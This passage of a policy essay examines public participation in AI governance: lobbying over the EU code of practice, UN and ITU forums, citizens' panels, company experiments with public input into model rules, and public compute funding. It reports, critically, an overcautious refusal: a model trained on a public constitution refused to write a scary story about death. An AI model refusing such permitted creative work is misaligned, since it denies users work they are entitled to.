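The drafters said they demoted these risks because other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, quotes this reason and answers that those laws don't cover the risks that come from general-purpose models. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) makes a related argument, that the Act requires providers to assess all systemic risks whatever duties other companies have.

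The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the US government was also pressing the Commission to loosen the Code and the Commission had committed to cutting regulation. The groups that wanted a stricter Code lost on this draft. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, although one representative said that staying let the Commission "rubber stamp it".

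The Commission had also hired three contractors, the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone had helped Microsoft bring its AI assistant to French companies, Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers, and CEPS's paying members included the largest technology companies. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups raised these ties in June 2025 with the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem democratically. Insiders said the contractors reviewed or summarised the written comments. If so, their work was influential, because a busy drafter may read a summary instead of the full submission.

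Complaints continued until the end. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the closing weeks. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The companies did not get everything they wanted either. CCIA Europe, which represents large and mainly American technology firms, still thought the Code disproportionate (Agence Europe, *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*).

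Correcting the text since then has been difficult. A Member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seemed to exempt some companies from recording the energy used to develop their models, which the Act requires. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026.

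### Summits, the United Nations and the ITU

Governments have also discussed AI at international summits, first at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Participation has grown. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bletchley involved few civil society groups. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 set up working groups and a steering committee that included outsiders, but restricted access to the main event. For the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian government put civil society sessions on the official programme and opened the summit to the general public.

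But the organisers kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives in New Delhi. Hickok and colleagues see a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups get more invitations to speak on panels but have little part in setting agendas or making decisions. More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which endorses cooperation between governments, companies and civil society but has no way to check whether anyone keeps its voluntary commitments.

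Hickok and her co-authors work for two organisations that want a larger role for groups like their own, and they ran an event for over 400 people in New Delhi. Their view that the discussions had little effect is partly an impression, and outsiders might have influenced officials in ways that don't show in the declaration.

The lack of a permanent secretariat makes things worse. Switzerland was not confirmed as host of the 2027 summit until the New Delhi meeting, so groups could hardly plan or raise money for it earlier. The Swiss have at least started consulting early. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop with over 65 participants that their communications office co-hosted in May 2026. Participants asked for travel money, help with visas, a formal role in setting the agenda, and a public register of who had promised what by when. The Swiss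 officials said they wanted an inclusive summit but had not yet settled its format, date or scope, which left them free to adopt or ignore these requests.

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created it by consensus so that all countries could discuss the subject with companies, academics and civil society. More than 4,200 people came from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The next session will be in New York in May 2027.

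Civil society groups had sent the co-chairs procedural requests in April. Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs* (2026) reminded them that UN members had already endorsed "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders". The UN took written contributions through a form that allowed 300 words to explain what would make the Dialogue a success, as the submission by the Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative (2026) shows.

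Civil society groups spoke in Geneva. A director of the Association for Progressive Communications gave a keynote during the high-level governmental segment, according to APC (2026), and the digital rights group Access Now spoke in the session on human rights. Globethics' *Civil Society Takes Its Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2026) was fairly favourable about the week and described governments, industry and civil society moving between the same rooms.

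Five civil society coalitions were more critical in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the Dialogue an important start, but thought it had too few women and Indigenous people, and too few opportunities for governments and others to talk directly. They asked the UN to help people get visas, confirm speakers properly, and give at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted people who could not travel, or who travelled but never got to speak, to have a way to contribute.

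Civil society groups' largest request was that governments base their AI rules on international human rights law and ban or suspend some uses, such as mass biometric surveillance. EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law in their statements, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. States that disagree this much are unlikely to agree to these requests just because civil society gets more speaking time.

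The day after the Dialogue, 180 people attended a separate meeting in Geneva. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) counts 70 civil society representatives among them, but only 19 from governments. Participants complained that international forums did not show how people's contributions shaped the results.

That same week, another UN body drew a sharper protest. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched an AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Executives from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and ZTE sit among its 44 members, alongside presidents and the heads of UN bodies, but nobody represents civil society or academia, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. The Spanish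 activist site Insurgente, in *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026), counted 27 members from companies and investment funds, though the site is partisan, so the exact number deserves some caution.

More than 45 organisations and experts protested in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). They asked for independent civil society and academic participation within the Commission, a permanent way to contribute to its work, and an explanation of how it relates to the UN Dialogue and other bodies. They noted that the ITU had spent two decades promoting a model of internet governance that includes civil society, and offered to meet the Secretary-General that week. The Commission's members had already been chosen, and its first meeting was due during the same few days.

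The stakes are lower than the Commission's name suggests, because it cannot make rules. Its task is to widen access to AI and build trust in it. Its model is a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010, yet a quarter of the world's population is still offline. Even so, the Commission's members will help to define what "AI for good" means. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear from those whom AI harms. These groups are therefore more useful early on, while the Commission is still choosing its priorities.

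### Who can afford to take part

The international civil society alliance CIVICUS surveyed organisations for its *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*. Only 17% were trying to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI, while about a third said they would like to.

Lack of money and lack of expertise were major obstacles, and they are connected because groups without money can't hire specialists. A Ugandan organisation said it lacked the knowledge to argue about AI policy and the funds to attend meetings about it. A respondent in Nigeria said the country lacked local experts who could test companies' systems for bias.

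Funding also affects what groups argue. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that money is plentiful for people who want to work with AI companies or help governments regulate, but disappears when they suggest that the police or welfare services don't need AI. If this is widespread, officials will hear much more about how to use a system than about whether to use it, however fairly they run the consultation.

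Groups in poorer countries that want to attend a meeting in Geneva or Paris need money for expensive travel and a visa that the host country may refuse. A summit open to everyone can therefore still attract mainly people who live nearby or whose employers pay for the trip. Online participation helps only people with a reliable internet connection, which respondents in South Sudan lacked. An organisation in Jordan said that language kept Arab groups out of international debates, most of which take place in English.

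Short deadlines favour large organisations too. Colombia's nine days might have been enough for a company with a policy department. Civil society groups often relied on one or two people to follow the whole EU process. One participant said big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined.

Much of the important argument is also about technical wording. In the third draft of the EU Code, companies had to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Van der Geest noticed that this left the companies to decide what was foreseeable. A volunteer could easily miss that and read the wording as a sensible clarification.

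Groups also need to know what they are commenting on. In the CIVICUS survey, 45% of respondents named secrecy about when and how organisations use AI as an obstacle, and 38% named developers' secrecy about how their systems work. A respondent in Afghanistan reported more direct obstacles, saying that security concerns and restrictions on its work kept it from any advocacy on AI.

The public can still influence AI policy. CIVICUS credits Brazilian groups with pushing back an early AI bill that favoured industry and relied on self-regulation. A more comprehensive bill replaced it, though Brazil had not yet passed it when CIVICUS wrote, and companies were lobbying hard against it. The Brazilian groups were dealing with elected legislators, who have to vote in public and so face more pressure than a ministry that collects comments through an online form.

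The Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition appeared in July 2026, tries to measure which governments consult the public well. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, explain that it scores countries partly on civil society's work on AI and on whether the government has ways to include such organisations in policy. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that countries did worst on the use of AI in public services. That category includes the measure of whether governments involve civil society, but it also covers procurement, staff training and public disclosure, so the poor result doesn't show that consultation is the weak part.

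The easiest improvement would be the duty to respond that civil society groups demanded before the Paris summit. When a US agency makes a binding regulation, courts expect it to respond to significant comments and may strike the rule down if it doesn't. NTIA was writing a report and the White House a plan, so neither had this obligation. A government could accept a similar duty for AI policy by publishing the main objections with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each. Australia did something close to this voluntarily.

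## Can citizens' panels shape AI rules and AI systems?

A citizens' panel, or citizens' assembly, is a group of citizens chosen by lot. Researchers often call it a deliberative mini-public. In the open consultations that Aaronson and Moreno studied, people decided for themselves whether to comment and did not have to listen to anyone who disagreed. Organisers use panels to avoid both problems. Governments have convened panels on AI policy, and AI companies have borrowed parts of the method to decide how their models should behave.

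### How a panel works

Belgium ran a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The presidency's official report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), gives enough detail to follow the method from start to finish.

The organisers posted 16,200 letters to people picked at random from a database of three million residents, and 1,170 of them (7.2%) signed up. From these volunteers the organisers drew 60 people by lot, using quotas for language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation and origin. Quotas correct for groups that reply less often, but these didn't cover interest in politics, which may be higher than average among people willing to spend three weekends discussing AI.

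The organisers tried hard to reach people who rarely volunteer. They sent half the letters to people in less favourable circumstances, paid each participant €320, provided childcare, and gave hotel rooms to those who lived far from Brussels. Even so, 47% of the panel had some higher education, against a target of 41%.

Participants then learn about the subject and question experts. The Belgian organisers began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health, defence and job placement, and experts answered questions the next day. Participants next split into small groups with facilitators, who try to give everyone a chance to speak. The Belgian groups worked on themes such as work, climate and education, and rotated so people could discuss several.

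On the third weekend, experts commented on the drafts, the participants revised them, and the whole panel voted. Nearly everyone approved all nine "key messages". One dissenter thought the panel knew too little about economics to say anything conclusive about it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper that proposes similar panels for decisions about data, reports that high agreement is typical of the format.

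Finally, the panel presents its text and officials respond. In Belgium, this happened at a ceremony on 25 May 2024. The method doesn't require officials to do more than thank the panel, so a panel's influence depends heavily on what officials promised before it met.

### What came of the Belgian panel

The Belgian foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the panel and chose AI as its subject. It asked the participants how they saw the development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by one of the firms that ran the panel, says that participants produced a vision of what was desirable instead of a list of recommendations. The organisers feared that detailed advice would soon be obsolete, but it is hard to check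 whether a government has carried out a vision.

The participants wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, schools to teach pupils how AI works, and humans to make the final decision in medicine. They also wanted decision makers to follow up on their work.

The panel came too late to shape the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, which negotiators had agreed on 9 December 2023, eleven weeks before the first weekend. The organisers hoped instead to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which EU leaders adopted a month after the ceremony. Dubravka Šuica, then a vice-president of the European Commission, congratulated the participants on an "impressive amount of work". According to a notice about the panel at Press Club Brussels, the participants' concerns differed somewhat from the AI Act, particularly on deepfakes and the environment.

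In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) identify no rule that changed because of the panel. They attended all three weekends and accuse the organisers of "citizenwashing", meaning that the panel lent public approval to policies that officials had already chosen under the influence of large technology companies. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, but Petit and Oleart saw none from trade unions or digital rights groups. The suggested reading included a book by Microsoft's president. Their most serious evidence is that the organisers changed the line-up of experts for the last weekend because they thought participants had been too critical of AI, which is hard to defend in a process meant to find out what citizens think.

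Petit and Oleart are less convincing about what the panel produced. They say calls for private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships dominated its economic proposals. But according to the official report, participants also called AI monopolies a danger to democracy and suggested a robot tax as one way to pay for retraining. On the environment, they wanted polluters to pay, though one member objected. A panel that served only to approve existing policy would probably not have written this.

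The charge fits the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds better. The Commission asked 150 citizens what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left out whether to develop them at all. Participants watched a promotional video from the carmaker Renault, and an improv group gave comic answers to their questions alongside the experts' real ones. Of the panel's 23 recommendations, one mentioned binding legislation and one mentioned penalties for companies. The strategy the Commission published that July cited the recommendations mainly where they supported the Commission's own arguments.

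### Other governments have mostly proposed panels

A commentary in Fortune (2023) proposed a global citizens' assembly to agree on limits for AI, with local assemblies to turn them into policy. Governments have done much less. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee included a citizens' assembly among the 85 recommendations in its first interim report (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*). The committee repeated the proposal in June 2026, and its vice-chair, who belongs to a governing party, was still urging the government to act (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

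The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report in which British academics ask the UK government for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The report came out of a March 2026 meeting of invited stakeholders, not a panel chosen by lot.

A university in French-speaking Switzerland held a citizens' panel on its own initiative. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents chosen by lot made 20 proposals in 2025, centred on privacy, transparency and human control. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, but no government had commissioned the proposals or committed to responding to them.

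The European Commission still holds panels on other subjects, and AI sometimes comes up. A panel on fairness between generations met for three weekends in late 2025 and touched on AI in its 24 recommendations. The Commission said it was reviewing them (European Commission's *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations*).

### How Americans' votes became rules for a model

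AI companies can act on public input faster than governments because they can train a model on it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

They built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a list of written principles called a constitution. The model writes pairs of answers to a prompt, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic then trains the model to give more answers like the ones picked. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the individual judgements of the crowdworkers who rate answers in other training methods.

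Anthropic's staff had put together the existing constitution. For the experiment, the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The panel involved no deliberation, because participants did not talk to one another.

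The researchers started the list with 21 statements of their own. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because chatbots at the time couldn't do that.

Polis places people who vote alike near each other on a map and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to 1,094, more than the number of participants, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers then scored each statement for "group-aware consensus", the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other that agrees.

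An invented example with 1,000 voters shows what this does.

| The AI should… | Group A (700 people) agrees | Group B (300 people) agrees | Everyone agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tell the truth | 95% | 92% | 94% | 0.874 |
| admit its mistakes | 80% | 92% | 84% | 0.736 |
| be creative | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.7225 |
| never give medical advice | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.525 |
| put marginalised groups first | 90% | 40% | 75% | 0.360 |

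A simple majority vote would make all five statements rules. A threshold of 0.5 removes the one about marginalised groups, because most of group B rejects it. At 0.723, the threshold in the real experiment, only the statements about truth and admitting mistakes pass. The smaller group counts as much as the larger one, so the statement about creativity misses by 0.0005 even though it has slightly more supporters than the one about admitting mistakes. A statement with 90% support in every group also scores lower when there are more groups: 0.81 with two, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four.

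The researchers chose the 0.723 cutoff for a practical reason, not a democratic one. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they hoped training would work better with a list of similar length, so they kept the 95 top-ranked statements. The median score was 0.70, so the cutoff fell near the middle of the ranking, where small differences in score determined which statements were included. If participants spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement got about 139 votes, only about 49 of them from the smaller group. The margin of error on that group's support would be roughly ten percentage points, so chance could have decided many of the close cases.

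*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula protects a minority only if it is large and united enough to form its own cluster. Suppose disabled people make up 10% of each cluster and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement would score 0.81 and become a rule.

The formula also removes the questions on which people most need a decision. The researchers offered one statement putting the common good above individual rights and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough support across the groups, so the formula excluded both. The model still has to answer questions where liberty and welfare conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to it.

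### How the public's model differed

The researchers merged similar statements to produce a public constitution of 75 principles. About half its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the baseline) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Some of this difference could be chance, because there was only one model per constitution,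 but the improvement on disability matches what the participants asked for.

The paper describes the models as equally harmless, which is slightly generous. Human raters preferred the baseline by 22 Elo points, which means they would choose it in about 53 of 100 comparisons. The paper calls this difference barely statistically significant.

Individual answers differed more. The public's model answered that the moon landing was not faked and explained the evidence, whereas the baseline declined to give a view. But the public's constitution also contained the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public's model refused a request for a very scary story about death, while the baseline wrote one. Most people who agreed with that principle probably did not want to rule out horror stories. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour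 so that they can see what an abstract rule would do.

The researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The experiment therefore shows that public input changed a model, but not that the model did what the public wanted.

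Anthropic and its partner set the question, moderated the statements and chose the threshold. They told participants that their answers would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". This was true of the experimental model, but Anthropic had not committed to using the results in its products. It did use a small part of them. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research.

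### From grants and forums to collective alignment

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with ways for the public to help set rules for AI. The teams designed their own processes, and OpenAI said in advance that the results would not bind it. Some of this work continued after the grants. For instance, *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the objectives and experts work out rules to achieve them. That would avoid problems like the scary story, provided the experts interpret the objectives faithfully.

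Meta's Community Forums were closer to a citizens' panel. For its forum on generative AI in October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The lab uses deliberative polling, in which participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. Meta and Stanford prepared the proposals that participants voted on, and Meta was free to ignore the results.

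Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, dismisses deliberative polls as interactive surveys because participants cannot write proposals together. Reber helps direct a project that is developing other forms of participation, so has a stake in the argument. The description is fair, but a fixed questionnaire measures how far people changed their minds and doesn't push them towards a joint text that hides their disagreements.

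In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a forum that would use the method with several companies at once, including Meta, Oracle and PayPal. The forum's topic was AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. A shared forum makes it harder for one company to tailor the questions to its own product, but each company still decides what to do with the answers.

OpenAI brought its own work in-house under the name "collective alignment". After pilot studies, it published an exercise in August 2025 in which it collected people's preferences and then changed its rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to read English. OpenAI showed each person between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain why. It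 didn't ask them to comment on its Model Spec, the long document that sets out how its models should behave.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model agreed with people about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time, so 80% is good but far from full agreement. The model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what they like, regardless of the Model Spec. OpenAI concedes that this earlier training probably affected how the model interpreted the document.

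The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system each turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI adopted some proposals and rejected or postponed others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. Participants had also favoured letting the models write erotica for adults and political material tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI adopted neither proposal.

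### Changed minds and changed rules

Organisers have better evidence that panels change their members' opinions than that they change anything else. Belgium gave its participants the same questionnaire at the start and the end, with answers from 1 to 5. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. (The official report calls the change in trust a rise of 26%, but 1.2 points is 46% of the starting score.)

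These changes are large for three weekends, and strange because the same people had just written a text warning of unemployment and lost pay. The organisers treat them as confirmation that panels are "transformative", but there was no comparison group. If Petit and Oleart are right about the experts, participants also heard more from AI's supporters than from its critics. Trust in the EU's institutions barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.4.

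More importantly, these figures measure the panel's influence on citizens. There is little evidence in laws or products that citizens gained power. Anthropic added one principle, OpenAI revised its guidance on political content, and the Belgian panel has no known effect on any rule. None of these institutions had promised to follow citizens' input.

The organisers have reasonable replies. Maarten Demarsin, who helped organise the Belgian panel, told Democracy Technologies that the aim was not to replace legislators. Huang and colleagues call their experiment a small and imperfect start, and they warn that it could distract from public input into how AI companies are governed. OpenAI argues that its participants judged single answers without considering the wider consequences. For example, someone may accept one tailored political message but object to a machine that can produce millions of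 them.

OpenAI's reply is a good reason not to adopt every majority view, but a weaker reason for leaving the decision to its own staff. Given several weekends and independent experts, a panel could also consider the wider consequences. OpenAI says it needs more deliberation before making larger changes, and citizens could take part in that deliberation instead of only supplying the preferences that start it.

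Binding panels would raise a problem of their own. Petit and Oleart cite the political philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that giving power to a few people chosen by lot rarely gives power to everyone else. Ireland avoided this by holding referendums on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018, after earlier Irish panels had considered both issues. A government could do something similar with a broad question about AI, such as which decisions a machine must never make alone. A referendum would be far too slow for the hundreds of detailed choices in a document like the Model Spec, but a company could let a panel decide a few of them and publicly explain any decision to overrule the panel on the rest.

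## Why should governments pay for large-scale model research?

A citizens' panel can question a company's claims about its model only if somebody outside the company can check them. Checking often takes a lot of compute. Universities would be the natural place to do it, but they have very little compute compared with the companies. Supporters of public funding want governments to pay for some of the compute that universities lack.

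### How big the gap is

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) collects the commonly quoted figures. Industry made nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia. Training compute for notable models doubles roughly every five months. A typical academic AI researcher had access to about four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and 85% of these researchers had no budget for renting cloud computers. The figures come from different sources and years, and some are more reliable than others.

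The industry share comes from Epoch AI's hand-picked list, where it reached 92% in 2025. Stanford HAI also counts 191 notable models from Google between 2014 and 2025, compared with 26 each from Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, which means doubling about every five months. Growth for notable models in general has been a little slower. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave 4.4-fold a year in September 2025, and Our World in Data, using the same database, gave 4.3-fold in December 2026. Allen and Taufer apply the five-month figure to notable models, though it fits frontier models better. The difference hardly matters here. A bigger problem is that about half the notable models, including many of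 the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

The survey behind the four-GPU figure is small and now rather old. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. About 60% were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could for weeks. Some complained of waiting two or three days for a turn, and 41% could not spread a job over several machines. Researchers short of GPUs may have been keener to answer, so the survey could exaggerate the shortage. Conditions also varied widely. One American liberal arts college had four GPUs in a single desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips.

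Khandelwal and colleagues then worked out what such hardware could train. They took models whose makers had published enough of the training recipe to copy, timed a few training steps on different GPUs, and multiplied the time per step by the total number of steps. Four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, could train the 1-billion-parameter version of the language model Pythia in 18 days with well-chosen software settings, or 41 days with default settings. Even with the better settings, the 2.8-billion-parameter version would take 71 days and the 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170. Universities can therefore train language models themselves, but nothing close to the size companies had reached by 2020, when GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

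Public research at the frontier looked cheap when Ganguli and colleagues compared the $5 billion Large Hadron Collider with the few million dollars it took to train a frontier model in 2022. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts its bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone at almost $10 billion. That is about twice the cost of the collider, though much of it presumably went on serving customers.

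### What public money would buy

A company has little reason to pay for research whose benefits it can't keep. If a study shows that a popular training method adds nothing, every competitor can use the result at once. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that connects images with text. Researchers credited its success largely to one part of its training method, until more careful comparisons showed that this part mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues say this correction took three years, and they think the field may have settled on the method too early. They want smaller groups to be able to run such comparisons too. But the follow-up study they cite came from Google researchers, so companies do some of this work themselves.

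Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025) make a longer-term version of the argument in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, a paper from a workshop that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported. They compare AI with the steam engine, whose power people could fully harness only after basic research into thermodynamics. They argue that physicists and mathematicians should likewise study why AI models behave as they do. Most of the workshop participants work at universities that would receive the money, but history supports their argument, because companies built today's AI on decades of basic research, some of which won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

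Independent scrutiny also requires research on large models. A team that could train only a 1-billion-parameter model would not have seen the arithmetic ability that appeared in the larger versions of GPT-3. Many teams instead use open-weight models released by companies. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. Much research therefore depends on companies' willingness to keep releasing weights.

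A publicly funded model could come with its training data, its code and a record of its training. Researchers could then change one thing, train the model again and see what difference it made, which they can't do when a company publishes only the weights. Such a model could perform well without being huge. OLMo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that it did about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its data.

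Public money also pays for training. Ferguson and colleagues credit it with producing the skilled workforce that made the United States a centre for AI companies. This is a good argument for funding universities, although it means taxpayers pay to train the companies' staff. The argument has probably become stronger in the US, which has more reason to train its own AI researchers and developers now that fewer are moving there. Stanford HAI found that the number moving to the US had fallen by 89% since 2017.

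Governments already pay for a good deal of academic work on these models. Hao and colleagues found that, of about 1,000 papers that named their type of funder, roughly 85% acknowledged government money and 29% company money. Only 15% of the papers they studied gave this information, so the shares across all the papers could be quite different.

### Who would get the money, and would it be enough?

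A large part of any public computing budget goes to the industry that the budget is supposed to counterbalance. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and the company made all ten of the GPU types that Hao and colleagues found most often. If a government rents instead of buying, it also pays cloud companies, some of which build frontier models themselves.

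A government can avoid much of the cost of renting from cloud providers by owning its machines. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, a machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to own in 2024, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The difference might be smaller if the ownership figure excludes electricity and staff. It is harder to avoid buying from Nvidia, but a government that owns the chips can at least decide who uses them.

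The money may also go to the universities that need it least. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive American universities supplied about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Smaller institutions lack the staff and time to apply for grants, and competition has increased. In the 2025 financial year, the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants, although its total funding held steady, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A programme could therefore increase inequality among universities even if it helps them catch up with companies.

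Critics can also say that public funding is too small to reach the frontier. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the planned US pool of compute, data and models for researchers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about eight hours. The award is one part of the public effort, but even $10 billion a year, the top of the range Fei-Fei Li suggested in 2020, would match only about three months of Anthropic's spending at that rate.

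If the aim is a public frontier model, I would call this objection decisive for any ordinary research budget.

The case for government funding of large-scale model research is much weaker if the aim is to understand models, because an experiment needs only a model large enough to show the behaviour being studied, and that is rarely the largest in the world.

Another objection is that every additional organisation able to train a powerful model might release it carelessly or lose it to thieves, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. This objection is in tension with the previous one, since a programme too small to reach the frontier can't add another builder there. Capabilities also spread without public help. The US think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. A public team that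 published its data and methods might still speed up the spread, but a government can attach conditions to the use of its own machines, such as a safety review before anyone releases a model.

### Does more compute make better research?

Plenty of good AI research needs little compute. If most of it does, governments might do better to pay for people than for chips. Two recent studies compared the hardware used for papers with the papers' success.

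Hao and colleagues used keywords to find 5,889 papers about foundation models among the 34,828 that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They used an AI model to extract the hardware details and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few that used far more raised the mean to 46. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, while total computing speed correlated more strongly. Academics led about three-quarters of the papers, even though companies build nearly all the notable models.

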